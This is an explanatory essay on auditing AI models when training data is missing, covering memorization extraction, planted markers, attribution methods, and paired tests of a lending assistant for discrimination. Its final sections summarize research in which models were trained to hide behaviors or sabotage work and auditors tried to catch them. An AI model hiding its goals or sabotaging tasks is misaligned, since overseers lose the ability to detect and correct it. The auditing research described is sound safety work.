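A model that can reproduce long passages of a novel word for word was almost certainly trained on them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this ability for 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book.

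A passage counted as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%. The threshold is low because the passage's probability is the product of 50 separate token probabilities. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, the passage would have a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

With a stricter cutoff of 1%, memorized passages covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's models. They covered only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books. Both novels were in Books3, which Meta used for training, so failing to extract a book is almost no evidence that it was absent from the training data. Most of the books and models in the study showed little memorization.

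Cooper and colleagues also tried the method on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. They found no memorized passages except copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these books, no other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³ percent. This is good evidence that the method rarely classifies a passage as memorized when the match is coincidental.

Extracting a text from a model does not show which copy the developer used. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce a few passages of a recent book, but they were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible. A developer could similarly say that the model learned a famous paragraph from quotations in other sources. That explanation would be much less plausible if the model reproduced most of a novel, although the text could still have come from an unauthorized copy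 on a website.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues found in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that commercial chatbots can also reproduce long passages from copyrighted books. They note that a German court, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, treated the memorized text inside a model as a possible infringing copy in its own right. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. If other courts agree, the owner of a heavily memorized work could base a claim on the model itself, with little need for the lost dataset.

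Few texts are so heavily memorized. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores on their membership test, of which 713 were in the training data. They could extract none of the 713 in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of being extracted.

### Planting random markers

Someone who expects a developer to take their data can plant evidence in it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that hides a random string in the code of a web page, where crawlers will read it but people won't. The site draws the string at random from a large set and later ranks the whole set by the model's loss. If the planted string is among the k strings with the lowest loss, the site concludes that the developer used its page. The false-positive rate is

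false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible strings)

For example, if the site drew one of 1,000 strings and the model ranks it in the top ten, the false positive rate is at most 1%. A string that had no influence on the model would have at most a ten in 1,000 chance of ranking that high.

Testing for a published string that a site chose at random suits a model whose training data wasn't kept better than any other membership test, because the tester needs no reference model and no knowledge of the other training data. The unused strings are a fair comparison group because the site chose at random. The site should record the draw before publication, perhaps with a notary, so that the developer can't claim the site picked the string afterward.

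The main drawback is that the owner has to plant the hidden text before the developer collects the data. The developer's filters may also strip it out. A single exposure may leave too weak a trace, so a site would do better to repeat the same string on many pages.

A less conspicuous method is to watermark the text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary in two and slightly favors words from one half. A model trained on enough of this text will favor those words too. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected the effect when 5% of the training text carried a watermark. Five percent is far more than one publisher would contribute to a large pretraining dataset, so watermarks are more likely to work for fine-tuning data.

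### Tracing a model by its training order

A model's losses also weakly reflect the order of its training data, because models retain recent examples better than early ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this to test whether one model derives from another. They measured the likelihood that the suspect model assigned to examples from the original model's training run, and calculated the correlation ρ between these likelihoods and the examples' positions in the run.

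If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation is due to chance, and the tester can calculate exactly how unlikely it is. For n examples, the test statistic is

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

A correlation of 0.01 gives t ≈ 1 for 10,000 examples, which could easily happen by chance. For a million examples, it gives t ≈ 10, which would almost never happen by chance.

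Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from two families of open models. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation between losses and training order by chance was around one in 100 million or less. They also found an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model. It was supposed to have trained on data without duplicates, but its losses followed the order of the version with duplicates, and the probability of this happening by chance was 10⁻⁶⁰.

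A regulator that has ordered a company to delete a model could use the test to check whether the company has released a fine-tuned version under a new name. The tester needs only some of the training data, in its original order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose just the order of the Wikipedia articles.

The calculation doesn't work for a stream that the model learned from as it arrived. Both the chats and the model's behavior may have changed over the months, which could produce a correlation without any memory of the training order. A developer could make the test valid by shuffling the chats within each hour and comparing only chats from the same hour, but the developer would have to keep some of those chats and a record of their order.

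### How differential privacy limits every test

Differential privacy, the combination of capped contributions and random noise that Google uses for Gboard, also limits what these tests can detect. Two numbers, ε and δ, describe its strength. For any possible result, the probability of that result when the training data includes a certain person is at most e^ε times the probability without that person, plus δ. "The test flags this person" is one such result, so

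true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

For example, if ε = 1 and δ is one in a million, a test with a 1% false positive rate can have a true positive rate of at most about 2.72%, whatever its method or computing power. A positive result can raise a 20% suspicion to about 40% at most. With ε = 8, the limit on the true positive rate is about 2,980%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%. A developer's statement that it used differential privacy is therefore not very informative without the value of ε.

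The guarantee also weakens for groups. For a group of 50 people, ε is up to 50 times as large, so a test that pools their data may still succeed even when a test on one person's data can't.

Strong differential privacy keeps a model from revealing people's data, but it also shields a developer that used data it had promised not to use. An applicant who had refused to let their data be used for training could not prove a breach by testing the model. An auditor would have to rely on the training log and the filtering code, and would also need the training code to check that the developer capped the contributions and added the noise.

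### Whether a developer could forge the answer

A developer accused of using a certain text might produce a training record that doesn't contain it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that such a record can be false even if it appears to lead to exactly the right weights. For a model with a single weight, a batch with gradients of 3 and 5 has the same average gradient as one with gradients of 1 and 7, so it produces the same update. A dishonest developer can therefore look for a batch that leaves out the disputed text but has nearly the same average gradient, and record that batch instead.

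In a real model, the averages have to match for millions or billions of weights at once. The paper nevertheless proved that close matches exist under ideal conditions. If the forger can keep drawing examples from the same source, the chance of a match within any chosen margin of error approaches 100% as the batches grow. Weights alone therefore can't prove that a developer didn't use a certain text, and the paper concluded that researchers should reconsider what it means for a model to "unlearn" its data.

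Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that existing forgeries are easy to detect. A verifier can take the checkpoint saved before a training step, train it on the batch in the record, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Even if the record is accurate, the two won't match perfectly, because computers round numbers and different hardware may add them in a different order. Suliman and colleagues measured these rounding errors for several types of neural network and found that the errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger.

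Suliman and colleagues also examined whether a forger could match an update exactly. For simple networks there may be infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid training data. An image, for instance, can't have a pixel with a brightness of −3.7. They suspect that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they haven't proved it.

This reply works only if the developer saved the batches and the checkpoints from before and after each step. The lender discarded the chats and saved only one checkpoint for every 24 updates. If it handed over a list of chats and said they were the training data, nobody could check the list by repeating the steps. Developers can avoid this problem only by creating evidence during training.

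### Testing the lending assistant

The applicant who refused training would probably learn little from a membership test on her own chat. The auditor could compare the checkpoints from the nights before and after the chat. Loan chats are short and formulaic, which may help, but the assistant also trained on about 850 other chats that day, many similar to hers.

The type of training also affects what a test can find. The lender uses reinforcement learning, which mainly changes the probability of the assistant's replies, so the auditor should test those rather than the applicant's words. If her chat did not end in a completed application, it may have received a reward of zero. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a chat with zero reward does not change the weights, so no test could find a trace of it.

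A pooled test is more promising. The auditor could collect chats from many applicants who refused training and match each with a chat from the same day by someone who agreed to it, so that both came from almost the same version of the assistant. If the lender respected the refusals, the replies to people who agreed should have gained more from that day's training. If both groups gained equally, the lender may have ignored the refusals, or the test may be too weak to show a difference. The auditor would probably need at least 87 pairs, the number in the OLMo experiment, and few applicants are likely to have saved their chats.

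If the assistant is still running, the auditor can plant markers. For example, the auditor could invent 1,000 employers and pick two at random. Twenty fictitious applicants would name the first employer and refuse to let their data be used for training, while twenty others would name the second and agree. All forty would complete their applications and get the assistant to repeat the employer's name. The auditor would then rank all 1,000 names by the probability that the next nightly checkpoint assigns to each in the same kind of reply.

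If the first name is in the top ten, the lender is probably training on chats from people who refused, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. If only the second name is in the top ten, this shows that the test can detect training, so the first name's low rank is evidence in the lender's favor. If neither name is in the top ten, the auditor can repeat the test with more chats.

This experiment shows only how the lender treats refusals now. To apply the result to the chats from March to May, the auditor would have to check the code history for changes to the filter since then.

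## Tracing a behavior to its cause without the data

Planted markers can show whether the lender trains on chats it promised to leave out, but not why the assistant began asking one group of applicants for extra documents. To find out why, an auditor needs data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behavior. This means estimating how the model would behave if the developer had left those examples out.

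### What attribution tries to predict

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat training and testing together as one function, f. Its input is a list that says which examples the developer included. Its output is a number that measures the behavior, such as the probability that the assistant asks a certain applicant for extra documents. The effect of a set of examples is then

effect = f(all examples) − f(all examples except the set)

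Retraining a large model to test every suspected cause would be too expensive, and it is impossible once the rest of the training data is gone. Attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining without doing it.

The cause an auditor finds for a behavior depends on what the auditor holds fixed. Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the software makes random choices during training. An auditor can therefore ask how a new model trained on different data would behave on average, or how this particular model would have behaved if the data had been different but the random choices had stayed the same. An applicant challenging a refusal cares about the second question, because it concerns the model used in her case.

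"Left out" can also mean several things. In the study of stock-market models described earlier, Ye distinguishes four levels of deletion. The mildest removes a period only from the values the model learns to predict. Stricter levels also remove it from the model's inputs, from statistics engineers derived from it, and from decisions such as tuning. Removing the period from the inputs as well eliminated about 25% more of the training examples. If the lender's software used past chats to set its rewards, leaving out a chat could mean just skipping one update, or also recalculating the rewards.

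Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of changing one training example while holding all the others fixed. For the lending assistant, they therefore miss how each update affected later conversations.

Researchers test a method by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining the model each time, and checking whether the method correctly ranked the subsets by their effect on the model's behavior. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than guessing.

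### Influence functions

The best-known shortcut is the influence function. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, gives the formula that Koh and Liang introduced in 2017:

influence = − g(behavior) · H⁻¹ g(example)

- **g(example)** is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It shows which way that example pulls the weights.
- **g(behavior)** is the gradient of the loss on the behavior in question. It shows which changes to the weights would make the behavior more or less likely.
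- **H**, the Hessian, is a table with a row and a column for every weight. It shows how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the example's pull in directions where the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place, and enlarges it where the weights can move freely.
- **The dot** means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

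A negative influence means giving the example more weight would lower the loss on the behavior, making the behavior more likely. If a model has a single weight, and g(behavior) is 2, g(example) is 6 and H is 4, the influence is −2 × 6 / 4 = −3. Removing this example from a dataset of 1,000 examples would raise the loss on the behavior by about 3/1,000, or 0.003.

Without the training data, an auditor can still calculate g(behavior), which requires only the weights and a test case. But g(example) requires the example itself, and H is an average over the whole dataset. A random sample of the data is enough to estimate H. If the lender had kept a random 2% of its chats, an auditor could use them to estimate H, then calculate the influence of any other chat that survives, such as one in an applicant's screenshots, but not of the chats that nobody saved.

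The formula also assumes that the model has trained until its weights settle, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes. The lending assistant's weights change every hour, so it doesn't meet this assumption.

### Tracing gradients across checkpoints

Another approach, known as TracIn, follows the training run step by step. A training step of size η on an example changes the loss on the behavior by about −η × g(example) · g(behavior). Adding up these effects, with the sign reversed, gives the example's score:

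score = sum of η × g(example) · g(behavior), over every step that used the example

The gradients in each term are computed from the weights at that step, though in practice an auditor uses the nearest saved checkpoint. A positive score means the example made the behavior more likely.

This formula has no H, so an auditor can compute it from the example, the dates on which the model trained on it, and checkpoints from around those dates, without the rest of the dataset. The lender has the checkpoints, so an auditor could score an applicant's surviving chat. But the auditor couldn't tell whether the score was unusual, because nearly all of the about 76,500 other chats used in training are gone.

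Gradient tracing also counts only the immediate effect of each step. An early example changes the weights, which changes what the model learns from every later example. Ilyas and Engstrom's method includes these later effects. It starts from the finished model and works backward through training. At each step it loads the model's saved state and the batch of data, so a developer that kept no batches can't use it.

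### Scoring chats before they disappear

A developer doesn't need to store the examples if it calculates the scores while it still has the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for doing this, called In-Run Data Shapley. It is named after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings. Each member gets the average difference it makes to the winnings when it joins, taken over all the groups it could join.

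Calculating this exactly would mean training on huge numbers of different subsets. Wang and colleagues instead divide the credit separately at each training step, where the weights change little enough for a simple approximation to work. The simple version of their method computes the same sum of gradient products that TracIn uses. A refined version adds a term for how the examples in a batch interact, so that twenty near-copies of a chat share the credit that one would have received alone. On GPT-2, an older language model, the simple version's estimate of the change in loss at a single step was generally within 10% of the true value, and the refined version's was within 4%.

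The calculation is cheap because of a shortcut. In one layer of the model, an example's gradient is the product of two lists: the layer's inputs, a, and the error signals that come back to it, e. For two examples with one input list each,

g₁ · g₂ = (a₁ · a₂) × (e₁ · e₂)

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient has a million entries, but the right-hand side uses only lists of 1,000, which the training software has already computed. Wang and colleagues add the test case to each training batch and use these lists to get the product of its gradient with each example's gradient. The simple version ran almost as fast as ordinary training, and the refined version took about twice as long.

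The scores do contain useful information. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on part of a public text collection and found that about 16% of the passages had negative scores under the refined version, meaning they made the model worse on the test text. A new model trained without those passages reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps.

The main weakness for a model that learns from a stream is that the developer must choose which behavior to trace before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also notes this problem for systems that learn in real time. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and calculating approximate scores for new behaviors later. But calculating those scores requires the training examples, so this doesn't help a developer that discarded them.

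Discrimination in lending is foreseeable, so the lender can still choose to test for it before launch. It could write a few hundred pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and score every chat by its effect on how differently the model treats the two applications in a pair. It could then delete the text and keep a number, a date and a score for each chat. This would not help with a behavior that nobody foresaw, such as OpenAI's goblins.

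The shortcut also applies only to plain gradient steps, but *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the method to Adam.

### Keeping compressed gradients

Nautival's system, Traceprop, keeps a compressed copy of each example's gradient, so an auditor can choose which behavior to trace afterward. It compresses the gradient by multiplying it by a fixed table of random numbers, which reduces millions of entries to a few hundred or a few thousand. This roughly preserves the products that attribution depends on, so gradients that point in similar directions still do after compression. For up to 100,000 examples with 4,096 numbers each, Nautival calculates that the similarity between any two gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, should be off by at most about 0.21, and most errors would be much smaller.

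Traceprop also collects the statistics for an approximation of H during training, so it doesn't need to read the data again. Nautival tested it on fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Traceprop slowed training by 2.6% for a model with a billion weights and by 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. LogIX, the best existing tool, slowed the same runs by 10.7% and 27.0%.

The most basic version of these summaries takes up 2 kilobytes per example, so the lender's 76,500 chats would need only about 150 megabytes. More detailed summaries take more space, but *LoRIF* (2026) shrinks them by storing each layer's compressed gradient as the product of two short lists. For a 64-by-64 grid, that means 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Such a system need not be hard to add to existing software, since *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a library that captures each example's gradient without any change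 to the training code.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. On a small model that Nautival trained from scratch, the scores correlated at 0.64 with the results of real retraining. When Nautival fine-tuned a pretrained model with 160 million weights to judge the tone of film reviews, the correlation was only 0.07, and LogIX did no better. According to Nautival, the pretrained model already had most of the skills it needed, so it barely depended on any single fine-tuning example. The lending assistant also began as a pretrained model, so scores for single chats may be mostly noise. Total scores for large groups of chats are more promising.

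A much simpler record sometimes works as well or nearly as well. When Nautival used gradients to find mislabeled training examples, ranking the examples by gradient size did as well as the more elaborate scores. In another test, on records from the American lender Lending Club, Nautival added up the scores by data source and ranked the right source first 67.0% of the time. A rule that used only the gradient of the decision, and no training examples, did so 61.9% of the time.

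An auditor can't read a compressed gradient. If chat 41,207 has the highest score and its text is gone, the score is useful only if the lender also recorded facts about the chat, such as its date, its reward and whether a document upload failed. A careful lender would also treat the compressed gradients as personal data. The attack on Gboard showed that an uncompressed update from one phone can reveal what its owner typed, and compression probably makes this harder but may not prevent it.

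### Three batches from the lending assistant

Suppose tests of the nightly checkpoints show that the disparity grew on one particular day. The lender deleted that day's chats but kept a compressed gradient for each hourly batch. A real compressed gradient would have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the method.

The auditor measures the gap between how often the assistant asks minority applicants and other applicants for extra documents, using matched pairs of invented applications. At the checkpoint from the night before, the auditor calculates how this gap would respond to changes in the weights, and compresses the result with the same random table that the lender used. Call this q, and suppose it is (3, −1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the effect of a batch with summary g is

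change in the gap ≈ −0.1 × (g · q)

| Batch | Stored summary g | g · q | Predicted change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | (1, 2, −1) | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | +0.1 percentage points |
| 2 p.m. | (−4, 2, −3) | −12 − 2 − 6 = −20 | +2.0 points |
| 8 p.m. | (2, 1, 0) | 6 − 1 + 0 = 5 | −0.5 points |

The auditor can check these predictions without the data. Suppose the other 21 batches have a combined effect of +0.3 points, so the predicted total for the day is +1.9. If tests of the two nightly checkpoints show that the gap grew by 2.0 points, the summaries account for nearly all of it. If the gap grew by 9 points, the auditor should not rely on the summaries.

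The 2 p.m. batch then looks like the cause, since the gap would hardly have changed without it. To learn more, the auditor needs the lender's log. Suppose it shows that document uploads failed in 19 of that hour's 36 chats, compared with about four in a normal hour. That would support the earlier suspicion of a flaw in how the software reads identity papers. If the lender logged only the time of each chat, the auditor couldn't trace the cause any further than the 2 p.m. batch.

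The lender could locate the change more directly by saving a checkpoint every hour and testing each one. If the assistant has 7 billion weights, each checkpoint is about 14 gigabytes, and 2,160 of them would need about 30 terabytes. The same number of 2-kilobyte summaries would fit in less than 5 megabytes. The lender also couldn't use hourly checkpoints to separate the chats within a batch, but could do so by keeping a summary of each chat.

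### Gunn's sketch of a training run

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, goes further and proves a limit on the prediction error. During training, the method prepares for deletions, so it can later predict how the model would have behaved if any small set of examples had been left out. The auditor can ask about any behavior that can be calculated from the weights, without choosing it in advance.

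The method works as follows:

1. The software gives each training example a random number r.
2. During training, it multiplies the example's effect by (1 − r × z), where z is an unknown, as in algebra. Each weight therefore becomes a short formula. For example, a weight might end up as 0.8 + 0.3z − 0.1z². The 0.8 is the ordinary trained weight, and the rest describes how it would respond if the examples counted for slightly more or less.
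3. The software repeats this k times with different random numbers, and stores the k sets of formulas.
4. To predict a deletion, the auditor runs the test on the stored formulas, so that the result is also a formula in z. The auditor then looks up the random numbers of the deleted examples.

If the dataset has n examples, the simplest version of the prediction is

change in behavior ≈ (n / k) × (c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + cₖRₖ)

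Here c is the coefficient of z in the test result for each repetition, and R is the sum of the deleted examples' random numbers in that repetition. The effects of the other examples cancel out on average. The full method also uses the terms with z², z³ and so on, which require complex random numbers.

The developer stores a collection of altered models and the seed that generated the random numbers, and doesn't have to store any training text. The calculation moves forward with training, so it could in principle process each chat as it arrives. But the auditor must specify the deleted examples by their position in training. Gunn's example begins by searching the training data for an artist's work, which is impossible without the data. The lender would instead need an index showing, for instance, which chats came from people who had refused training.

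Gunn proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the prediction is no more than

ε × α(4√d)

The developer chooses ε and δ, and d is the number of deleted examples. The function α describes how sensitive the behavior is to changes in the data. The guarantee depends on an assumption Gunn calls stability, that successive terms in the formula for the behavior shrink quickly enough to keep α finite. The guarantee would be useless if a tiny change to the data could make the behavior jump unpredictably.

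The work grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as much. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Gunn's proof sets k above 80,000, and each repetition takes more computation than an ordinary training run. A smaller k may work in practice. Gunn used k = 500 in an experiment with microgpt, a tiny model that learns to generate names. He predicted how well the model would handle the name "max" if its training data had not included the 18 names containing an "x". Predictions that used the higher powers of z came closer to the result of real retraining than predictions that used only the first power.

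Gunn describes these experiments as extremely minimal. They required two changes to the standard training recipe, and they don't show how stability changes with the size of the model or the dataset. Even with k = 500 and terms up to z³, the stored formulas would take up at least 1,500 times as much space as the model. The lender's chats would be far smaller, so the lender's only reason to prefer the sketch would be privacy, and Gunn warns that careless use of deletion methods can harm privacy. Someone who can compare the model's behavior with and without a particular chat may learn something about it.

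### Stand-ins for the missing data

Most developers have kept neither scores nor gradients, so a later auditor has to work with substitutes. One is Morris and colleagues' method of picking public passages that match the change in a model's weights. It did less well on two harder tasks than on sorting news articles. When the task was sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, a model trained on the chosen passages reached 60% accuracy, compared with 40% for one trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. On film reviews, the figures were 64%, 55% and 81%.

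Morris and colleagues also tried to find substitutes for the data used to fine-tune models to predict web text. For a model with 3 billion weights, the passages their method chose reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. For a model with 1 billion weights, the method's passages gave a perplexity of 2.61, but picking the passages the model predicted best gave 2.63. Most of the improvement for the smaller model may therefore have had little to do with matching the direction of training.

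The results depend heavily on which collection the passages come from. For the encyclopedia task, accuracy was 59% with passages from Wikipedia but only 11% with passages from a different set of film reviews. No public collection closely resembles the lender's chats, so the auditor would do better with chats from the lender's backups or new ones saved after the complaint. The nightly checkpoints would also help. Morris and colleagues had only the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so they had to estimate the stages in between by interpolating linearly.

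Calculating influence scores on stand-in data can be circular if the data was chosen for its effect on the model's weights. If an auditor picks chats about failed uploads because training on them moves the weights in the right direction, a high influence score for those chats is no further evidence that similar chats caused the behavior.

An auditor could calculate influence scores for the assistant's underlying language model on a rebuilt public dataset, such as RedPajama, to find which documents in it promote the behavior. But a source missing from the rebuilt dataset, such as the books in Books3, would have no score. If the missing source was the most influential, the next most influential would top the list instead.

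High influence scores also depend more on subject matter than on exact wording. Wang and colleagues took passages from GPT-2's training data and had another model write new texts on similar topics. Among about 320,000 training passages, the original ranked about 146th on average by influence on the new text, but only around 21,000th by shared words. A document that an auditor rebuilds on the right subject could therefore score highly even if the developer never used it.

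An auditor who can't get the weights either might calculate gradients on a public model that the developer started from, or even on an untrained model of the same design. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* suggests that these gradients can still give a useful signal, though it notes that using them departs from the theory.

### Training small models on a suspected cause

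If the auditor already suspects a cause, the most convincing approach may be to train some models with that cause and others without it, and see which ones show the behavior. This experiment does not require the original data.

Ye's study shows how to design such an experiment well, although Ye had all the data. It compared 3,200 pairs of models. The two models in a pair had the same design and random choices, but one model's training data left out a certain year. Ye repeated each comparison with ten sets of random choices so that chance in a single run couldn't decide the result. In some pairs, which served as a placebo, Ye instead removed the same number of examples at random, to separate the effect of losing that year from the effect of having less data.

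In the experiment, removing the data from 2020, the year of the COVID crash, improved the forecasts of all three useful types of model in every test year, so an auditor cannot assume that valid data always helps. Each retraining took between 3 and 18 minutes on one chip, and the whole study took about 600 hours of computing time. A large language model would cost far too much to retrain thousands of times, so an auditor would use small models.

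For the lending assistant, the auditor could train small assistants on simulated applicants in three ways:

- The document reader often fails on identity papers from the minority group.
- The reader fails equally often overall, but at the same rate for every group.
- The reader never fails.

With ten runs of each, the auditor needs 30 small models. If only the uneven failures lead the assistant to request more documents from the minority group, the flaw can cause the disparity.

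The experiment can't show that the flaw caused the disparity in the real assistant. The simulated applicants may behave differently from real ones, and a small model may learn different habits from a large one. The auditor can reduce the second problem by starting from the lender's checkpoint from the night before the disparity appeared. Evidence from the day it appeared, such as the failed uploads at 2 p.m., would then connect the experiment to what happened.

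### How well attribution works when the data is available

Until recently, even auditors with the full dataset got poor answers from the best methods for tracing a large model's behavior to its cause. The table shows how closely several methods' predictions matched the results of actually retraining the model.

| Model | Method | Correlation with real retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 |
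| Small image classifier | Best earlier method | 0.25 |
| Language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 |
| Language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions | Earlier methods | About 0 |
| Small language model trained from scratch | Nautival | 0.64 |
| Language model with 160 million weights, fine-tuned on film reviews | Nautival | 0.07 |

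Ilyas and Engstrom's figures are for removing a random 1% of the data, and their method became less accurate as they removed more, up to 20%. Gunn points out that methods like theirs, which add up the effects of single examples, may also fail when the removed examples are closely related, as the chats from one ethnic group might be. Ilyas and Engstrom's method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for every behavior the auditor asks about. It also works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which sometimes requires a different training recipe.

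A lender that deleted its chats can no longer use this method, but even with every chat, it would have had trouble without the random choices and the saved states of training. The chats from 2 p.m. would have been most useful simply for an investigator to read. There were only 36, so one person could have read them all in an afternoon.

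## Auditing the behavior itself

An auditor can measure the lending assistant's disparity by testing the nightly checkpoints, even if nobody can trace what caused it. Choosing what to test for is harder than running the tests.

### Paired applications

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used paired applications to test four small open models for discrimination. They made two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. One version kept the applicant's actual neighborhood, which had a large minority population. The other moved the applicant to a mostly White neighborhood with similar income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the neighborhood's minority share but never the applicant's race.

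Three of the four models refused the minority-neighborhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of those versions and 34.0% of the matching White-neighborhood ones. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from those New York neighborhoods, it cited "Other", which an applicant can't correct or dispute, for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones. An audit that counted only approvals would have missed this difference, so the auditor should record the lending assistant's document requests and stated reasons as well as its recommendations.

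The prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use.

In their tests, telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. If the lender responds to a complaint by adding a sentence about fairness to the assistant's instructions, the auditor needs to run the test again.

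### The test for the lending assistant

For the lending assistant, the two applications in a pair differ only in whether the applicant's name suggests the minority group. In a pilot of 100 pairs on the day-90 checkpoint, suppose the assistant asks for extra documents in only one of the two versions 16 times. The auditor can then estimate how many pairs the full test needs:

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × (share of pairs with different outcomes) / gap²

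The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap with a 5% false-positive rate. For a gap of 5 percentage points, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 500 pairs. A gap half as large would take four times as many. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| | Other version: asked for extra documents | Other version: not asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority version: asked** | 150 | 110 |
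| **Minority version: not asked** | 50 | 690 |

The assistant asked 26% of the minority versions for extra documents and 20% of the others.

gap = (110 − 50) / 1,000 = 6.0 percentage points

standard error = √(110 + 50 − (110 − 50)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.25 points

95% confidence interval = 6.0 ± 1.96 × 1.25, or 3.5 to 8.5 points

Only the 160 pairs with different outcomes contribute to the gap. The assistant's replies are partly random, so some pairs would differ even if names had no effect, but those pairs would split about evenly. A split as uneven as 110 to 50 would happen by chance only a few times in a million. Agarwal and colleagues used the same comparison, called McNemar's test. Without the matching, the auditor would need more than twice as many applications for the same precision.

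The confidence interval accounts only for random variation. If the 1,000 pairs reuse the same twenty life stories, the true uncertainty is larger. A name can also suggest age or social class, so the auditor should use many names for each group. If the software often fails to read one group's identity papers, typed applications may not reveal it. The auditor should run a second set of pairs with the same name but different kinds of identity papers, uploaded as an applicant would upload them.

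For this kind of test, submitting more applications probably helps more than looking inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and had a second network estimate how differently each one treated two groups. If the second network was large enough, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifiers' internal activity cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifiers were far simpler than a language model, but the same reasoning applies to language models because a gap between groups is a difference in outputs.

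Access matters more if the lender might cheat. A lender that runs the test on its own servers could answer one application with the model's reply to another. Goyal and colleagues simulated this trick, and a detector that saw only the classifiers' decisions did no better than guessing. The auditor can avoid the problem by running the checkpoint on a machine that the lender doesn't control.

### Searching for problems nobody has reported

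Auditors can design a paired test only for a problem they already suspect. To look for other problems, such as an assistant that invents fees when an applicant seems confused, they use red-teaming, which means trying many prompts that might provoke bad behavior. AI agents can now do much of this work.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such agents do. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a bias toward Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining internal activity helped with some models but sometimes gave the agent false leads.

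Success also depended on how the models had learned their behavior. For models that had learned it from example conversations and been trained most strongly not to confess, the agent's success rate averaged only 22.2% across tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the stronger models now available would probably do better. Even so, an agent's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there is none.

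A human auditor can catch what an automated auditor's summary leaves out. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, identified all five within two hours, largely by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The automated auditor had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they had little effect on averages over thousands of others. This was an easy case because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide.

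### How much training data helped in Anthropic's auditing game

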